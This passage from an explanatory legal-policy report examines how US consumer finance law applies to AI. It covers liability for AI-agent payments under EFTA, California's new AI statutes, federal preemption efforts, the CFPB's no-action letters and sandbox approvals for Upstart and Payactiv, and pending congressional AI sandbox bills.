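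She would have done better with a credit card. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that were not delivered as agreed, and Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of those losses. Card networks have also begun to write their own rules. Visa requires providers of AI agents to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. Google's payment protocol requires cryptographic signatures that tie a purchase to what the consumer asked for, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. These rules may prevent mistakes and make it easier to prove what happened, but they do not change who is liable under EFTA.

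The example is a problem for Chopra's view because a bank that applies EFTA to agents with no exemption for AI leaves the customer with the whole loss. The exception for furnished access makes some sense when a customer lends a card to a relative, whom they chose and can confront, but less sense for software that millions of people use because of its advertising. The CFPB could clarify what counts as furnishing a login, but only Congress can remove the exception because it is in the statute.

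### California's laws about AI

California has also added new laws to its older ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than 20 laws on AI and related subjects, many of which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. AB 489 is the closest to Chopra's concerns among the new laws listed in DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025). It forbids companies that develop or deploy AI from suggesting, through advertising or the way a system talks, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The licensing boards can enforce it, and many of them are now part of Chopra's agency.

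A company facing an unlicensed-practice case could cite AB 489 against him, arguing that California would not have needed a new law if the old licensing laws already covered AI. The argument is weak because AB 489 covers implying that one has a license, while the older laws also cover doing the work without one. A chatbot could state in every message that it is not a doctor and still diagnose people. The new law also makes developers' responsibility explicit, which would otherwise have taken a lawsuit to establish.

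Other measures are stricter on software than on people. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relied primarily on the system, a human would have to corroborate its output. A manager who fires someone on a hunch needs no such corroboration. Omaar would probably object to the unequal treatment, but the bill doesn't contradict Chopra, who denies only that AI gets an exemption and had already accepted that machines may need their own rules.

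Tobey and colleagues list employment, advertising, health care and chatbots among the main subjects of the 2026 bills, but not payments, so the customer with the missing $1,200 would probably have to look elsewhere for help.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Chopra's reliance on general laws may be useful if the federal government restricts what states can do about AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the government to withhold federal funding from states that adopt AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026). Such an order pressures states but does not cancel their laws.

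Congress could override these state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two House members, one from each party, have published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Bans on practicing medicine without a license and on deceiving borrowers do not target AI development, so under that wording Chopra's agency could keep enforcing both. AB 489 is more vulnerable because it names developers, although it restricts what their products imply to patients, not how they build the models. A broader federal bill covering any state action over the use of AI would be a more serious threat to the agency.

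The Federal Communications Commission has also asked whether state AI laws are obstructing telecommunications services. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general replied that the notice was too vague to support any action and that the commission lacked the authority to act, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The inquiry relies on a provision about state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications, which has little to do with a bank's chatbot or a medical license.

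## Special treatment for single firms: Upstart, Payactiv and the sandbox programs

Like Congress, the CFPB can give a company relief from consumer financial law. Between 2017 and 2022, it ran programs that gave several firms special treatment, starting with Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Chopra ended the programs in 2022, then brought them back in a much stricter form in his last weeks as director.

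### Letters and approvals

In a no-action letter, the CFPB stated that it did not intend to act against a firm's product. The letter did not make the product lawful, and customers and state attorneys general could still sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), the original 2016 policy required that a product offer substantial benefits to consumers and face substantial uncertainty about how the law applied. In 2019 the agency streamlined its review and widened what the letters could cover.

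That year the CFPB also introduced sandbox approvals, which gave firms stronger protection. If the CFPB concluded that certain features of a product complied with the law, a statute shielded the firm from liability for relying on that conclusion in good faith. Three statutes contain such safe harbors: ECOA, EFTA and the Truth in Lending Act. Congress wrote them in the 1970s, so the approvals departed less from consumer financial law than the word "sandbox" suggests.

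Chopra therefore could not argue that the law forbids this kind of relief. He and the programs' defenders disagree about who should receive it and on what terms. The safe harbors also protect companies that follow the CFPB's official rules and interpretations, which are open to everyone, so the agency can often resolve a legal question for a whole market without singling out one firm.

It is less clear whom an approval protects a firm against. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) says that an approval cannot bind states or private plaintiffs, but it also says that the recipient has a safe harbor "to the fullest extent permitted" by the statutes. ECOA's safe harbor removes liability without distinguishing between plaintiffs, so a lender with an approval would probably have a good defense against lawsuits by its customers too.

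### Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that banks use to make personal and car loans. Its model considers applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. In September 2017 the CFPB gave it a no-action letter, promising not to enforce ECOA against the company over the model.

In August 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had produced itself, under a testing plan agreed with the agency. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a conventional model would have, and average interest rates on the approved loans were 16 percent lower (for example, 16.8 percent instead of 20 percent).

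Senators wrote to Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, in February 2020 about a report that lenders' use of educational data could disadvantage borrowers of color. The CFPB nevertheless renewed Upstart's no-action letter that November. Upstart listed on Nasdaq on 16 December with an initial market value of $1.88 billion. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform.

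The CFPB later implied that the letter had helped Upstart get ahead. It said that other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter, and outsiders seemed to interpret the letter as a finding that the model complied with ECOA. The timing proves little, because interest rates were very low in 2021 and lenders generally could raise money easily. The agency's evidence of how outsiders read the letter is also thin, because it cites only one academic paper.

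The 2020 letter required Upstart to notify the CFPB before significantly changing the model. On 13 April 2022, Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB said that it needed time to evaluate them, and that Upstart responded by asking it to end the letter so that the company could change its model without review. The agency ended the letter on 8 June.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFPB "rescinded" the letter because Upstart wanted to go beyond the model the agency had approved. The CFPB's account is more detailed, and the agency issued its termination order in response to Upstart's request. The two accounts are similar, though, since Upstart left voluntarily because the agency would not clear the changes as quickly as Upstart wanted.

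The episode shows a practical problem with approving AI products one at a time. A lender improves its model by retraining it and adding data, but an agency can vouch only for the version it has examined. After waiting eight weeks, Upstart valued the freedom to update its model more than the CFPB's promise.

### More approvals and a racial gap

Around the time of the stock listing, several nonprofits objected to Upstart's use of educational data, and the company agreed to appoint an independent monitor. The monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, examined whether the model complied with ECOA and found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants, meaning gaps that were unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter. Personal-loan lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so testers usually estimate it from names and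 addresses, which introduces some error.

The CFPB dates the monitor's final report to March 2023 in one footnote and March 2024 in another. The later date is more likely to be right, because the footnote with the earlier date also misdates the senators' letter, putting it in 2023 instead of 2020.

The monitor's finding is consistent with the CFPB's 2019 figures because the CFPB compared Upstart's model with a conventional one, whereas the monitor compared groups of applicants under Upstart's own model. For example, a conventional model might approve 40 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, and a new model might approve 50 percent and 25 percent. The new model would approve a quarter more people in each group, but the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 25.

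Neither comparison shows whether Upstart broke the law. Under the disparate-impact test that then applied, the answer depended partly on whether a model with a smaller gap could have met Upstart's needs equally well. Relman Colfax ended the monitorship after it and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance. The letter was meant to deal with legal uncertainty, but it ended without anyone settling the main legal question about the model.

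### Payactiv

Payactiv, whose case involved no dispute about AI, lets workers draw earned wages before payday. In a sandbox approval of 30 December 2020, the CFPB reasoned that this was not "credit", because Payactiv did not assess workers' credit risk or make them pay fees. The approval gave Payactiv a safe harbor under the Truth in Lending Act. The agency gave no other company in the business such an approval, although its reasoning would seem to cover any rival offering the same terms.

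In 2022 the CFPB found evidence suggesting that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented the approval as an endorsement. On 3 June it told the company that it was considering ending the approval. Payactiv then asked the agency to end it, and the agency agreed on 30 June.

The CFPB later proposed an interpretation that would apply to all such products. The Congressional Research Service says it arguably contradicts parts of Payactiv's approval. If that approval had still been in force, Payactiv could have been protected by a reading of the law that the agency was abandoning for everyone else.

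### Chopra's reasons for ending the programs

Both policies expired on 30 September 2022, according to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022). The agency kept a separate program for testing new disclosures. In the "carveout" speech a year later, Chopra said the agency's review had found that firms used their status to imply to investors and the public that they had an endorsement or exclusive rights. The review also found that firms had not fully complied with the terms of their relief and that the programs did not appear to have promoted innovation across the market.

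Payactiv is the best evidence for the complaint about endorsement, though the CFPB described only "evidence suggesting" that the marketing was misleading. The complaint about broken terms is harder to assess because Chopra named no firms. Upstart is a poor example because, by the CFPB's account, it notified the agency of its planned changes as the letter required and then asked to leave the program. In the 2025 policy, the agency complained of "bait-and-switch" tactics by firms that changed their products after negotiating terms, which seems too harsh a description of Upstart's conduct.

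Chopra's claim about innovation rests on very few cases. The CFPB's Office of Innovation granted only ten no-action letters or similar orders, and Banking Dive described the sandbox program as seldom used. Ten grants were unlikely to transform consumer finance. The number may be low because companies saw little value in the relief, or because the CFPB was slow to grant it.

Defenders of sandboxes argue that uncertainty about the law keeps useful products off the market, especially products from start-ups that know little about financial regulation. ICBA, which lobbies for small banks, supported the CFPB's programs because it thought they fostered innovation. Some state attorneys general thought the programs gave useful certainty while protecting consumers, but others complained that they undermined the states' own enforcement.

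The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain, whose financial regulator has admitted successive groups of firms to one since 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used the firms' staggered entry to estimate the sandbox's effect. They found that after entering, firms raised about 15 percent more capital and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. The firms were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

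These results support the defenders' claim that a sandbox can help young companies, but they also fit Chopra's complaint. The researchers attribute part of the effect to investors having less doubt about the firms, and a regulator's decision to admit a firm may reassure investors in much the way Chopra objected to. Higher fundraising doesn't show whether customers got better products or whether equally good rivals outside the sandbox raised less as a result. Britain's sandbox also centers on supervised tests with real customers, so its record is only a rough guide to what a promise not to enforce ECOA would do.

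Chopra's objection to favoritism is persuasive, but on its own it does not justify strict enforcement. The CFPB could treat rivals equally by relaxing a rule for all of them, which some supporters of the idea call a regulatory "beach". Chopra's case against a beach depends on his separate argument that the rules protect people and that firms compete better when everyone follows them.

### The January 2025 versions

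On 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump returned to office, the CFPB began accepting applications again. Chopra signed the new sandbox policy, and the CFPB attached the same named set of conditions to no-action letters. Several of them respond directly to the earlier trouble:

| Problem under the old programs | Condition in the 2025 sandbox policy |
|---|---|
| Upstart and Payactiv had relief that similar companies lacked | The CFPB invites competitors to apply and approves nothing for one firm alone |
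| Payactiv's marketing suggested an endorsement | Recipients may not advertise their approval |
| Firms changed their products after agreeing terms | An approval ends automatically if a material change takes the product outside its description, unless the CFPB has approved the change |
| The public had too little say | The CFPB publishes each application and accepts comments for 60 days |

The CFPB also said it would turn away firms that had faced enforcement over consumer financial law in the past five years, and would generally turn away those that hired its former lawyers as outside counsel. Approvals would normally last two years. An applicant had to prove that its product filled an unmet need, and could not do so merely by saying that approval would let more people use it.

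The policy presents these conditions as corrections to the old programs. It does not explain why Chopra wanted to revive programs that his agency had called ineffective. He may have expected the next administration to restore the 2019 versions and hoped that a stricter policy would be awkward to loosen. If so, few people thought it would work. National Mortgage News' *CFPB issues new fintech sandbox and no-action letter policy* reported that the incoming leadership would probably rescind both policies. Eamonn Moran, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Banking Dive that this version would not last but another would. Moran used to work for the CFPB, so under the new conditions the agency would generally have refused to consider his clients' applications.

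A company would have had good reasons not to apply. It would have to describe its idea in public (though the CFPB promised to keep confidential details private) and wait at least two months, and the agency would offer the same protection to its competitors. The company could not mention the approval to customers, and it would have to accept CFPB examinations if it was not already subject to them.

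The conditions are also hard to meet together. An applicant has to offer something the market lacks, yet the CFPB will not approve it unless another firm wants approval on the same topic. A company with a truly original product may have no such rival, and a rival that exists could block the approval by not applying. The program would have worked better for a legal question that many firms share, such as whether a common kind of wage advance is credit, but the CFPB can answer such a question for everyone with a rule or an interpretation.

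Automatic rescission is the biggest obstacle for AI lenders. It would stop a lender from using an approval to protect a model the CFPB had never seen, but it would also recreate the problem that drove Upstart away. The agency hoped to decide on changes within 30 days of receiving a complete application, which is fast for a regulator but slow for a company that retrains its model every week. A lender could ask for a description broad enough to cover routine retraining, but the CFPB would then know less about what it had approved.

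The policies did not last long enough for anyone to find out. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with other guidance, after they had been in force for four months (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025). The comment period on a single application would have taken half that time. Moran also predicted a return to something like the programs of Trump's first term, but the CFPB does not appear to have issued replacements. Firms may feel less need for a promise of non-enforcement from an agency that has cut back its enforcement. The statutory safe harbors remain, so a future director could issue new policies.

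### AI sandboxes in Congress

Some members of Congress want to write AI sandboxes into statute so that they no longer depend on who is director. In July 2025 French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) with another Republican and two Democrats. Two senators from each party introduced a companion bill. A similar proposal had expired with the previous Congress.

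As introduced, Hill's bill would make seven federal financial regulators, including the CFPB, each set up or designate an "AI Innovation Lab". A regulated firm could ask the agency to waive or modify a regulation for an AI product, and would have to propose another way to comply. The agency would have to approve any application that more likely than not met the bill's standards. It would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120. If it had not decided by then, the application would take effect automatically.

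Suppose a nonbank finance company asks the CFPB to relax Regulation B's rules on adverse action notices, and offers to send rejected applicants a general explanation and a phone number instead. If the agency is short of staff and 240 days pass without a decision, it can enforce those rules only in the way the company proposed. ECOA's own requirement to give reasons would still apply, because the bill lets firms seek relief from regulations, not statutes. The bill limits enforcement by federal financial regulators, so a rejected applicant could presumably still sue under ECOA, although much of the detail that would help her win is in the regulation.

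Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the bill would apparently let companies "exempt themselves" from consumer protection law because they use AI. This objection is a little unfair because firms would have to apply and explain themselves, though automatic approval makes it less so. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) complained that firms would have to show that their projects posed no systemic risk to the financial system or risk to national security, but not that they posed no major risks to consumers. Firms would have to explain how they would manage a project's risks, but consumer protection is only one of several public benefits they may choose to demonstrate.

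Regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe practices. If a project put consumers in immediate danger, an agency could ask a federal court to stop it. The association considers this process too slow for AI. Civil rights and consumer groups also oppose the bill, and Public Justice (2025) published a letter of opposition from 64 organizations.

Hill's bill lacks most of the safeguards in Chopra's 2025 policy. Under the bill, rivals may apply together, but the regulator does not have to invite them, and a single firm can receive relief. Chopra wanted to publish every application, but the bill bars agencies from naming the participants in their annual reports to Congress.

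The House committee approved the bill 33 to 19 on 13 May 2026 (ACA International, 2026). It reported an amended version to the full House on 24 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, 2026), so some of the original provisions may have changed. A separate proposal, the SANDBOX Act, would allow waivers of federal rules for AI well beyond finance. The Center for American Progress calls it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

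The full House does not appear to have voted on Hill's bill as of early December 2026. The Senate version went to the Banking Committee in July 2025 and has shown no sign of progress since. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they become law first.
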